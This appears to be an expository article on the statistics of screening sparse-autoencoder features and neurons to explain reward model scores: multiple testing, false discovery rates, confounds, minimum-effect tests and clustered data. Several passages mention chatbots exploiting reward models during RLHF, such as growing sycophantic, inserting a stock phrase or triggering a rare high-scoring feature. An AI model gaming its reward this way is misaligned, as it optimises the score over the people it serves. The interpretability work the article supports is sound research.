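# False discoveries when searching thousands of features to explain reward model behavior

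## Reward models, features and how the search works

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring the response. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use it to train chatbots, because it can score far more responses than human raters could. The score comes with no explanation, so researchers look for one inside the network. They check thousands of internal quantities for a relation to the score and offer the few that track it best as an explanation of what the model rewards. When so many are checked, some will seem related to the score by chance alone. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem.

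### What a reward model computes

Developers usually start from an existing language model. Such a model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds, at each layer and for each token, a list of a few thousand numbers called the hidden state. Its last component normally converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. For a reward model, developers swap that component for one with a single output, the reward head. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying these models, writes the result as

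$$r(x,y) = w_r^\top h_{\text{final}}(x,y) + b_r$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h_{\text{final}}$ the hidden state at the last token, $w_r$ a list of learned weights and $b_r$ a constant.

The training data are pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. Call the preferred one $y_c$ (chosen) and the other $y_r$ (rejected). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability of preference:

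$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as it can, which means minimising the loss that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, write out:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, its predicted probability of being preferred is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the rejected response scores 2 points higher.

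A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change the loss, so a score of −7 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to that prompt. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) warn about this in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* before showing any scores. A researcher who correlates a feature with raw scores across 500 different prompts is partly correlating it with offsets between prompts, which training does not determine. Using score differences between responses to the same prompt cancels these offsets.

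### Why people want to know what the score responds to

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write the kinds of responses that scored well. Chatbots seem to learn the reward model's mistakes this way. The method in *BiasReducer* (2026) edits a reward model to rely less on surface attributes, and chatbots trained with the edited version were less wordy and less sycophantic.

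Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found a length bias in every one, though its direction varied. An older model gave higher scores to wordy answers to school maths problems. Several of the newest penalised wordiness so heavily that they could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained an expression of doubt.

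*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a case in which the reward model FsfairX scored a long, heavily formatted answer about an invented "autumn hormone" above a short, correct one about chlorophyll. The margin was 0.0156, which is a preference probability of 50.4% under the Bradley–Terry model, so the two answers nearly tied when the correct one should have won clearly.

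A reward model's values can also come from the language model it was built on, so reading the preference data would not have predicted all of them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten open reward models and traced differences in their values to the underlying language models. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

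Explaining a reward model's behavior doesn't strictly require looking inside the network. A commenter on Riggs and Brinkmann's post asked whether their search beat the ordinary practice of reading high-scoring responses, guessing at a cause, and editing a response to check the guess. That practice was enough to find length bias. Riggs answered that features are a source of guesses, and also show when an edit has changed something besides its target. For example, shortening a response may also remove its final full stop. A wide search is appealing because nobody has to know in advance what to look for, but it means testing every feature.

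### Neurons, probes and sparse autoencoders

A *feature* is any internal quantity that a researcher scans. The simplest kind is a neuron. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the hidden state, so a model like Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 131,072 across its 32 layers. Shinoda and colleagues count 2,232,320 neurons in FsfairX, which also has 32 layers, so they evidently include units elsewhere in each layer as well.

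A linear probe is a direction $p$ in the space of hidden states, and its output for a hidden state $h$ is the dot product $p^\top h$. A quick way to build one is to average the hidden states over each of two contrasting sets of examples, subtract one average from the other, and rescale the difference to length 1. Fein and colleagues built a probe for hedging this way, using pairs of examples with the same question and answer, except that one version opened with "I'm not entirely sure".

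Probes need someone to think of the contrast first. Neurons do not, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates, as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a small second network that researchers train on the hidden states of the first, and it rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, give the basic form:

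$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry $z_j$ is the activation of one feature, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises the error between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$, plus a penalty on the total activation, so most entries of $z$ are zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

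The smaller dictionaries in *Llama Scope* have eight features for each of the hidden state's 4,096 coordinates, or 32,768 in total. Another common size is 16,384, which Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used in *SAFER* for a dictionary trained inside a reward model. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features for every layer of seven models. Each dictionary covers one layer, so a search through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B with the smaller Llama Scope dictionaries has 1,048,576 candidates.

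There is a shortcut that needs no responses at all. Substitute the SAE's reconstruction into the formula for the score, as Nadaf does, and the score becomes approximately

$$r \approx \sum_j z_j\,(w_r^\top d_j) + \text{constant}$$

with $d_j$ the direction of feature $j$. The number $w_r^\top d_j$ is then what one unit of that feature adds to the score. This is fine for a dictionary that sits right before the reward head. A feature in a middle layer reaches the score through further, nonlinear layers, and its alignment with $w_r$ can miss much of what it does. Zhang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by building a reward model whose head reads the SAE features directly. For reward models that already exist, researchers mostly go to the data.

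### A screen, step by step

The screen is the step that scores every feature for its association with reward and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which are called hits.

The search starts with a set of scored responses, commonly a few hundred. Shinoda and colleagues used 500 examples, and *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs. Riggs and Brinkmann used the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps out of roughly 160,000, and they acknowledge that this misses many features that matter elsewhere in the data.

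A response may have hundreds of tokens, and every feature has an activation at each one, so the researcher next pools these activations into one number per feature per response. Shinoda and colleagues use only the activation at the last token, where the reward head computes the score. Sun and colleagues average over tokens, and Shi and colleagues sum over them. The pooling method can determine what the screen finds. A sum grows with the number of tokens, so a feature that fires at a steady rate gets a bigger total on a longer response, and will track the score of any reward model that favors longer responses. Last-token pooling misses a feature that fires in the middle of a response but is inactive by the end. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study of feature labels, compared last-token pooling with averaging, and only last-token pooling cleanly separated its test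 conditions from their baselines.

Now the researcher has a table with one row per response, one column per feature and an extra column for the score. For each feature the screen computes a single statistic. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, list the usual choices as correlations, differences between class means, and separate tests for each feature. With $a_j(y)$ for the pooled activation of feature $j$ on response $y$, the correlation compares $a_j$ with the score across all responses. The difference, over $n$ pairs, is

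$$D_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a_j(y_{c,i}) - a_j(y_{r,i})\big]$$

If every response is labelled either "chosen" or "rejected", with equal numbers of each, a feature's correlation with the label equals $D_j/(2s_j)$, where $D_j$ is the difference in mean activation between the two groups and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the feature's activation over all the responses. Dividing by $s_j$ changes the ranking. Ranking by $D_j$ favours features with large activations, while ranking by correlation favours features that separate the two groups consistently, even if their activations are small.

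The researcher then sorts the features and keeps the top ten or the top hundred. The screen would return that many even if none of the features had anything to do with reward.

The last step is labelling. The Qwen Team describe the standard method, which is to show a capable language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask for a short description of what they share. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how relevant each top feature was to safety. A label can make a hit very persuasive, but it shouldn't, because the labelling step doesn't use the score. A feature that activates on wedding vocabulary will get a clear label whether or not weddings affect the reward.

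### Three searches with similar names

Papers use nearly the same words for quite different searches, and "reward feature" could describe a hit from any of them.

The search described so far compares features from inside a reward model with that model's own score. Riggs and Brinkmann did this with about 32,000 features in each of six layers. They found, among others, URL features that lower the score and "Thank you. No problem!" features that raise it.

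A search can also compare the features of a model that generates answers with the reward those answers earn. The reward may come from a correctness check instead of a reward model. For example, Xu and colleagues looked for neurons in a language model that predict whether its own answer to a maths problem will be right. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search, which compared 16,384 features between high-reward and low-reward solutions. In that search, the model under study read solutions from a public pool rather than generating its own.

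The third kind compares features of the response texts with human preference labels. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues trained SAEs with just 32 features on text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) and asked which features predicted the annotators' choices.

Finding a feature in a search of human preference labels is weak evidence that a search of reward model scores would find the same effect, and vice versa. Many sets of human labels are known to favor longer answers, as Movva and colleagues note, yet several of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested give long answers lower scores. For URLs, the scores from Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model do agree with the labels. Another commenter on their post counted strings in the dataset behind the model and found "https://" only in the rejected response 940 times and only in the chosen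 one 199 times.

Some studies search the features inside a reward model but compare them with something other than the model's score. Shi et al. use the dataset's labels, which the score does not always match. Shinoda et al. and Sun et al. look for features that track attributes such as length or Markdown formatting, and do not use the score to rank them.

### From one p-value to 16,384

Suppose a researcher picks one feature in advance and checks it on ten pairs of responses, each pair to a different prompt. In nine pairs, the feature is more active in the higher-scoring response. Is that good evidence that the feature is related to the score?

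The test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of "no relation" that the data may lead us to reject. Here it is that each pair behaves like a fair coin toss, with the feature as likely to be more active in the lower-scoring response as in the higher-scoring one. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Ten fair tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, of which 11 contain nine or ten heads and another 11 contain nine or ten tails, so the p-value here is 22/1,024, or about 0.021. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

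A p-value of 0.021 means that a feature unrelated to the score would show an association at least this strong, in either direction, about 2.1% of the time. It is not the probability that the feature is unrelated to the score. For a single feature chosen beforehand, this is respectable evidence of a real association.

If a search tests the same ten pairs against a dictionary of 16,384 features, none of which is related to the score, on average 352 features will still agree with the score in at least nine pairs or disagree with it in at least nine. About 32 of these will agree in all ten pairs or in none.

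Ten tosses make a coarse test, because the next result down, eight out of ten, already has a p-value of 0.11. With a few hundred responses and a finer statistic, the false positive rate can be very close to the 5% that the threshold allows. The expected number of hits from features unrelated to reward is then 16,384 × 0.05, or about 819, and for a dictionary of 32,768 features it is about 1,638.

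## What makes a hit false

Those 819 hits are false if "this feature tracks reward" is a claim about prompts beyond the ones in the study. But researchers use the same words for weaker and stronger claims, so whether a hit is false depends on which claim they mean.

### Five claims and their null hypotheses

For a randomly drawn prompt and response, let $A$ be the pooled activation of the feature under test, $A_{\text{rest}}$ the activations of every other feature in the dictionary, $C$ a list of measured confounds such as response length, and $R$ the score. $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

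| Claim | Null hypothesis | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample: the two go together in these prompts | The correlation in the sample is 0 | Arithmetic |
| Marginal: they go together in the population of prompts | $A \perp R$ | Correlation tests, sign tests, shuffling the scores |
| Conditional: the feature adds information beyond the other features | $A \perp R \mid A_{\text{rest}}$ | Regression on all features at once, knockoffs (synthetic decoy features) |
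| Confound-adjusted: the association survives control for confounds | $A \perp R \mid C$ | Partial correlation, comparing responses of equal length |
| Causal: the feature affects the score | A stated change to the activation leaves the average score unchanged | Ablation, steering |

A claim about only the responses in the sample needs no p-value. If a feature's correlation with the score is calculated as 0.12 over 500 responses, the claim is wrong only if the calculation is. Sometimes a claim about the sample is enough, for instance when the 500 responses are a fixed benchmark and the question is why the reward model did badly on it.

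A claim that a feature is marginally associated with the score should specify the population it covers. Riggs and Brinkmann searched the pairs with the largest score gaps, so a small p-value from those pairs supports a conclusion only about other pairs with large gaps. Most screens also test only for zero correlation, which is a weaker condition than independence. If a reward model scores moderate hedging higher than either extreme, a hedging feature can strongly affect the score and still have no correlation with it.

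In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) created a confound by adding typos to film reviews, but only to those that started with a vowel. They then scored all the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. Starting with a vowel should have almost no effect on the score, but when they compared average scores, it seemed to lower them, and the apparent effect grew as they added more typos. They then had a language model rewrite each review to switch its first letter, and rewrite the result to switch it back. Both rewrites fixed the typos, so the two versions differed in little except the first letter, and comparing their scores gave an effect of nearly zero. On the reviews with added typos, a feature that detects initial vowels would be a true marginal hit but a false causal one. A larger sample would not have revealed the error, because initial vowels and typos really are associated in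 those reviews.

The example is easy because it has only one confound, which the researchers added themselves. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) describes a simulated population in which many traits correlate equally with one another but none causes any other. An investigator estimates the effect of one trait on another, using regression to control for one, two, four or eight of the remaining traits. If every pair of traits correlates at $r$, the correlation left after controlling for $n$ other traits is $r/(1+nr)$. When $r$ is 0.3, the remaining correlation is 0.23 after controlling for one trait and 0.09 after eight, though the true effect is zero. Controlling for length and Markdown formatting may similarly leave a spurious correlation if both partly reflect something unmeasured, such as effort.

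Adding more prompts does not remove unmeasured confounding. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (2026) shows that when a confounder is unmeasured, better data make a statistically convincing but non-causal estimate more likely. In the terms of *The Certainty Bound* (2026), a larger sample reduces uncertainty about the association but not about the causal effect.

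Adjusting for confounds can also be too strict. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) picks an unwanted attribute, such as length, and defines every underlying variable that is statistically dependent on it as spurious. This rule is reasonable for building a reward model that ignores length, but using it to judge hits would discard a feature that represents supporting evidence, because answers with evidence tend to be longer. The confound-adjusted null is more lenient because it keeps such a feature if the feature is still associated with the score among answers of the same length.

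For the causal null, write $r(h)$ for the score as a function of the hidden states $h$, and $\Delta$ for the change that an edit to the feature makes to them. The null is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(h+\Delta) - r(h)\big] = 0$$

Testing one of the other nulls cannot replace testing the null of no causal effect. *A Kernel Test for Causal Association via Noise Contrastive Backdoor Adjustment* (2021) constructs two datasets with no causal effect. In one, the two variables are dependent, and in the other, they are dependent given a third variable. Guo and colleagues prove that, for SAE features, observational scores generally do not determine the effect of an intervention. Two kinds of causal claim are also easy to confuse. Rewriting a response measures how an attribute of the text affects the reward, possibly through hundreds of features, while editing an activation measures the effect of one feature.

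### Why almost no correlation is exactly zero

A reward model in normal use has no randomness in it. The same text produces the same activations and the same score every time, so all the variation in both comes from variation in the text. Take the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of feature activations, $R = \sum_k w_k z_k + \text{constant}$. The covariance of feature $j$ with the score is

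$$\text{Cov}(z_j, R) = w_j\,\text{Var}(z_j) + \sum_{k \neq j} w_k\,\text{Cov}(z_j, z_k)$$

The covariance is a sum of thousands of terms. Even if $w_j$ is zero, the feature will co-occur slightly more or less often than chance with features whose weights are not zero, and those terms would have to cancel exactly for the covariance to be zero. The exception is features that never fire, which do have zero covariance. For nearly every other feature, the marginal null, read literally, is false. Nonlinear layers change the formula, but an exact zero would still be a coincidence.

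A feature whose true correlation with the score is 0.01 accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variance. It passes a 5% threshold about 5.6% of the time with 500 independent responses, barely more often than an unrelated feature would, but about 98% of the time with 160,000.

*Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) describes a "crud factor" in social science, where everything correlates to some extent with everything else. Meehl and David Lykken had cross-tabulated 15 variables, including birth order, religion and leisure activities, from a questionnaire given to 57,000 high school seniors in Minnesota. All 105 pairs were significantly related. They then split the variables more finely into 45, and 92% of the 990 pairs were significantly related. For example, Lutherans of one synod were more likely to play an instrument or sing than Lutherans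 of another. Meehl insisted that these relationships were facts about the world rather than chance errors, and with 57,000 students they were stable.

Meehl objected to researchers treating such facts as confirmation of their theories. Suppose a researcher pairs a worthless theory with two variables at random and flips a coin to predict the direction of their correlation. If true correlations average 0.30 and each comparison group has 37 people, the test detects a difference about 64% of the time, and the predicted direction is right half the time, so about one in three worthless theories is confirmed. Similarly, with enough prompts, a random guess about whether an SAE feature raises or lowers the score will come out significant in the predicted direction nearly half the time.

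The comparison seems fair, because features respond to the same text, roughly as students' traits depend on the same genes and upbringing. But the size of the background correlation matters, and it could be quite different in a reward model. *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), a review of how psychologists use the idea, argues that they often invoke crud to dismiss small effects they don't like, with little understanding of what it is or whether it can be estimated. Interpretability researchers have less excuse for this, because they already have the table of activations and scores and can plot the correlations of all 16,384 features.

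If every marginal null is false, no marginal hit is a false discovery, so even a list of 5,000 features has a false discovery proportion of zero. The hits can still have the wrong sign. With 500 responses, the 0.01 feature has the wrong sign in about a quarter of the cases where it passes the threshold.

### Minimum effects

The obvious repair is to stop testing against zero. Choose a correlation $\delta$ below which nobody would care, and make the null hypothesis

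$$H_0: |\rho_j| \le \delta$$

where $\rho_j$ is the feature's correlation with the score in the population. A hit is now false if the true correlation is smaller than $\delta$, and plenty of features will meet that description.

In a minimum-effect test with $\delta = 0.1$ and a 5% error rate for a single feature, the observed correlation must exceed about 0.17 with 500 responses, or 0.104 with 160,000. The thresholds for a test against zero are 0.088 and 0.005. As the number of responses grows, the minimum-effect threshold approaches 0.1, while the threshold for the test against zero approaches zero.

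The same boundaries can be used to test whether an effect is too small to matter. PsyTeachR's *Equivalence Testing*, a chapter of teaching material, explains how to run this test and how to set the smallest effect size of interest. Using both tests, a researcher can sort features into those that clearly matter, those that clearly don't, and those for which the data are inconclusive. Failing to reject zero is much less informative, because it can happen when the effect is negligible or when the sample is too small.

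Someone still has to choose the minimum effect size $\delta$, which is easier to interpret in score points than as a correlation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.1 points turns an even preference into 52.5%. That looks negligible for ranking two existing answers, but it may matter in RLHF, where training can lead a chatbot to put a stock phrase in every answer if the phrase raises the score by 0.1 points. The right minimum therefore depends on how the explanation will be used, and a confidence interval for the effect size lets readers apply their own.

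*The Crud Factor*, an interactive web page, has a different proposal, which is to compare a correlation with the background. Its null hypothesis is that the feature's true correlation is a typical draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{crud}}$. For an observed correlation $r$ in $n$ responses, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{|\operatorname{atanh}(r)|}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{crud}}^2 + 1/(n-3)}}$$

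where atanh is a transformation that barely changes small correlations. The term $1/(n-3)$ shrinks as data accumulate and $\sigma_{\text{crud}}$ doesn't. Suppose the background has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a feature correlates with the score at 0.08 over 160,000 responses. Tested against zero, it is 32 standard errors away. Tested against the background, $z$ is 1.6, which is not significant, and beyond about 400 responses more data would hardly have changed that.

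This changes the claim from "related to the score" to "more related than features usually are". That is useful for deciding which features to look at first, but it's a poor way to define a false hit. If a reward model really uses a thousand features a little, their effects make up the background, and none will stand out in the test.

### When the weights are there to read

In the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built, the score is exactly the sum of feature activations times learned weights. Feature 13950, which GPT-4o labelled as derogatory and offensive content, has a weight of −0.000828, so one more unit of its activation lowers the score by that amount when the other activations are held fixed. Because this effect is read directly from the model's weights rather than estimated from a sample, a significance test does not apply to it.

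A menu doesn't show what people order, though. How much a feature matters in practice depends on how often it fires and how strongly, and in particular on whether its activation differs between the responses under comparison. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, the average contribution of feature $j$ to the gap between them is

$$w_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_j(y_1) - z_j(y_2)\big]$$

The weight is known, but the expectation has to be estimated from a sample of prompts. Each estimate has sampling error, so searching thousands of features for the largest value can select one that is large only by chance.

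A feature's weight and its correlation with the score can even have opposite signs. Suppose an apology feature has a weight of −1, a careful-refusal feature has a weight of +3, both have variance 1, and they correlate at 0.8 because careful refusals usually contain apologies. If nothing else affects the score, the apology feature's covariance with the score is $-1 + 3 \times 0.8 = 1.4$, and the correlation is about 0.61. A screen would correctly show that apologies go with high scores in these prompts, but it would be wrong to conclude that apologies raise the score, because their weight is negative.

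For an ordinary reward model, the formula from Nadaf gives such weights only approximately.

### Four hard cases

**Two near-duplicate features.** SAEs often spread one concept over several features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls this splitting. Suppose two features both fire on URLs and correlate at 0.99, and later layers lower the score if either one is active. Both are true marginal hits, but neither adds much once you know the other. Only 2% of each feature's variance is independent of the other, so a regression that includes both needs about 50 times as many prompts for the same precision, and will probably show no clear effect for either. Ablating one feature alone does nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. A researcher who relied on conditional tests and single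 ablations could wrongly conclude that URLs don't affect the reward model's score.

Such redundancy seems to be common. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that it can make a feature the model uses look dispensable, and Nadaf uses it to explain a mismatch in the reward model Skywork. In one pair of responses about helpfulness, a sublayer in the last layer made the largest direct contribution to the score gap, 5.60 points, but swapping its activation between the two responses had almost no effect. This result covers one pair and a whole sublayer, but the same reasoning applies to features. Here, it makes sense to test the two URL features together.

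Whether a feature has duplicates also depends on the dictionary. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A conditional hit in one dictionary can therefore stop being a hit in a larger one, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

Suppose a reward model favors length, and a feature fires on closing summaries, which only long answers have. The feature's marginal association with reward is real, but suppose it disappears among answers of equal length. The usual conclusion is that length was a confound and the hit is false. This is often right. In the search by Nagilla and colleagues, for instance, high-reward solutions were also longer than low-reward ones.

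A feature that correlates with response length may be part of how the reward model detects length. In that case, length drives the feature and the feature drives the score, so controlling for length removes the effect the researcher is looking for, and a real hit fails the adjusted test. Observational data can look identical whether the feature affects the score or only correlates with length, so only an intervention on the feature can distinguish the two cases.

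Suppose a feature fires on only 0.1% of prompts but adds 5 points to the score each time. If scores have a standard deviation of 3, the feature's correlation with the score is about 0.05, and its average contribution over all prompts is 0.005 points. Given enough data, a minimum-effect test with $\delta = 0.1$ will classify the effect as negligible. In a sample of 500 prompts, the feature has a 61% chance of never firing. Yet 5 points is enough to raise a 50% preference to 99.3%, and a chatbot in training could learn to trigger the feature constantly.

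The problem here is the null hypothesis, which concerns an average that includes prompts where the feature does not fire. Reber and colleagues distinguish the average effect of an attribute over all responses from its average effect over the responses that have it. Tests of rare features should measure the second effect, on prompts chosen because the feature fires there.

**A true hit can have the wrong label.** Zhang and colleagues list feature 60427 as "Ethical considerations", with a positive weight. Of the three texts they print for it, one is about privacy, another is about equality and respect, and the third is a stock closing line unrelated to ethics, "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Three texts are too few to show that the label is wrong, but suppose the feature mostly detects polite sign-offs. Its weight would still be positive and it would still be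 a true hit under every null in the table, but the claim that the model rewards ethical considerations would have no support.

No correction for multiple testing can catch this error, because it lies in a different hypothesis from the one being corrected. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank a label based on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They want the label to predict activation on unseen texts, including near misses chosen to make its predictions fail. For feature 60427, the near misses would be ethical advice without a sign-off and recipes with one.

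## How many hits chance produces

Suppose 200 features in a dictionary of 16,384 track the score. The other 16,184 are null, meaning that their correlation with the score is zero or too small to distinguish from sampling error. A screen keeps every feature with a p-value below 0.05, and each real feature has an 80% chance of passing (the test's power). The screen returns about 160 real hits. It also returns 5% of the null features, or about 809, so about 83% of the 969 hits are false.

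With a threshold of 0.001 and the same power, the list contains 160 real hits and only about 16 false ones, so about 9% of it is false.

### The false share of a list

The share of a study's hits whose null hypothesis is true is its false discovery proportion, or FDP. If a share $\pi$ of the features are real, the threshold is $\alpha$ and the power is $w$, then

$$\text{expected FDP} \approx \frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi\,w}$$

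The formula divides one expected count by another, which is not quite the expected value of the ratio, but with hundreds of hits the difference is negligible. The researcher chooses $\alpha$ and can estimate $w$ for an effect of a given size. Nobody knows $\pi$ in advance, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Real features out of 16,384 | False share at p < 0.05 | False share at p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
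| 20 | 98% | 51% |
| 200 | 83% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 31% | 1% |

Readers cannot judge how far to trust a list of features from the p-value threshold alone. With a threshold of 0.001, few of the listed features are false discoveries if the reward model uses thousands of features, but about half are if it uses twenty.

Keeping the power at 0.8 while lowering the threshold requires stronger correlations or more responses. With 1,000 independent responses, a feature needs a true correlation of about 0.09 with the score to have 80% power at a threshold of 0.05, and about 0.13 at 0.001. If all 200 real features have a correlation of 0.09, their power at the stricter threshold is only 31%. The list then has about 62 real hits and 16 false ones, a false share of 21%, and misses the other 138 real features. Restoring 80% power takes about 2.2 times as many responses.

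The formula depends only on the share of features that are real, so a bigger dictionary does harm when the extra features are mostly null. If only 200 of the 1,048,576 candidates across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B were real, even the 0.001 threshold would let in about 1,050 false hits, or 87% of the list. The true number is probably higher than 200, since one concept tends to show up in many layers, but it is unlikely to be 64 times higher.

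These are averages over many hypothetical repetitions of the study. Correlation between features doesn't change the expected number of false hits, but it makes the actual number vary more. If the null features were independent, the count at 0.05 would nearly always fall within 60 of 809. In practice, if the high-scoring responses in one sample happen to include a few too many recipes, every feature that fires on ingredients, oven temperatures or serving sizes can pass together. A single study may therefore get many more or many fewer false hits than the formula predicts.

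The share of hits that are false is an average over the whole list. Hits that barely pass the significance threshold are false much more often than hits with tiny p-values, which is one reason to publish the p-values and not just the feature names.

### The largest correlation among unrelated features

When a screen keeps the top ten features instead of applying a threshold, the useful number is the largest correlation that chance will produce among the null features.

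With $n$ independent responses, a null feature's correlation with the score varies from sample to sample roughly as a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 responses that is 0.032. To estimate the largest of $m$ such correlations, find the height $z$, in standard deviations, that only one feature in $m$ should exceed:

$$m \cdot P(|Z| > z) = 1, \qquad |r|_{\max} \approx \frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

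For 16,384 features, $z$ is 4.0, so the largest correlation produced by chance is about 0.13. It stays below 0.15 in about 19 out of 20 searches. The ten largest chance correlations will all exceed about 0.11.

The largest correlation expected by chance depends much more on the number of responses than on the size of the dictionary. With 16,384 features, it is 0.127 for 1,000 responses, about 0.18 for 500, and about 0.39 for 100. Increasing the dictionary to 1,048,576 features raises the figure for 1,000 responses only to 0.155.

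The bell curve poorly approximates the distribution of chance correlations for features that fire on only a handful of responses. If a feature fires on only one of 1,000 responses, its correlation with the score depends only on that response's score, so one response with an extremely low score gives every feature that fires on it alone the same strong correlation. Shuffling the scores and recomputing the largest correlation avoids the approximation, because the shuffled data contain the same rare features and the same extreme score.

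*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses a permutation test in a search unrelated to reward. It compares each SAE feature's mean activation between two labelled groups of text and records the largest difference, which was 31.55. When the labels were randomly reassigned 200 times, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. The test automatically accounts for the number of features searched, because it compares the largest real difference with the largest difference from each reassignment.

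The test rejects the hypothesis that every feature is null, which is little evidence about any particular feature. The feature with the largest raw difference ranked only 15th on the paper's main ranking, which uses standardised differences. The top feature in that ranking had a raw difference of 11.87 and would also have passed, since 95% of the shuffled maxima fell far lower, between 0.60 and 3.34.

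### Dependent responses

Everything so far assumes that the responses are independent, but in reward data they often aren't, because a typical dataset has several responses to each prompt. Ten answers to a question about tax law will all activate tax-law features. Their raw scores will also be similar, partly because training doesn't determine the offset shared by all the scores for a prompt.

The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is the correlation between a quantity's values on two responses to the same prompt, or equivalently the share of its variance that lies between prompts. Here $\rho_a$ is the feature's intraclass correlation and $\rho_r$ is the score's.

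The damage is easy to calculate. Rescale the feature $a$ and the score $r$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that their correlation over $N$ responses is the average of the products $a_i r_i$. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the sum of these products is

$$\sum_i \sum_j \text{Cov}(a_i, a_j)\,\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)$$

Each response paired with itself contributes 1. Paired with each of the $k-1$ other responses to the same prompt, it contributes $\rho_a \rho_r$, and paired with responses to other prompts it contributes nothing. The variance is therefore larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor known as the design effect:

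$$\text{deff} = 1 + (k-1)\,\rho_a\,\rho_r$$

The two correlations multiply, so clustering in only one of the variables does not produce extra chance hits. For example, a feature can be identical in all ten answers to a prompt without adding chance hits, as long as the scores of those answers are uncorrelated.

With ten responses per prompt and both correlations at 0.7, the design effect is 5.4. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect, so 1,000 responses to 100 prompts carry about as much information about this correlation as 185 independent responses. The null correlations are $\sqrt{5.4}$, or 2.3, times as spread out as the standard test assumes. A null feature therefore looks significant at the 5% level if its correlation is at least 0.84 true standard deviations from zero, which is the case for 40% of null features. The largest null correlation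 rises from 0.13 to roughly 0.3.

Lowering the threshold, which worked so well for independent data, does not rescue this screen. About 16% of null features have a nominal p-value below 0.001, so the researcher expects 16 false hits and gets about 2,540. Even if all 200 real features pass as well, 93% of the list is false. The table gives the same calculation for milder clustering, and for tokens:

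| Data treated as independent | Design effect | Null features passing at p < 0.05 | False hits at p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly independent responses | 1 | 5% | 16 |
| 2 responses per prompt, both correlations 0.7 | 1.5 | 11% | 110 |
| 10 responses per prompt, both correlations 0.3 | 1.8 | 15% | 230 |
| 10 responses per prompt, both correlations 0.7 | 5.4 | 40% | 2,540 |
| 300 tokens per response, feature correlation 0.1 | 30.9 | 72% | 9,000 |

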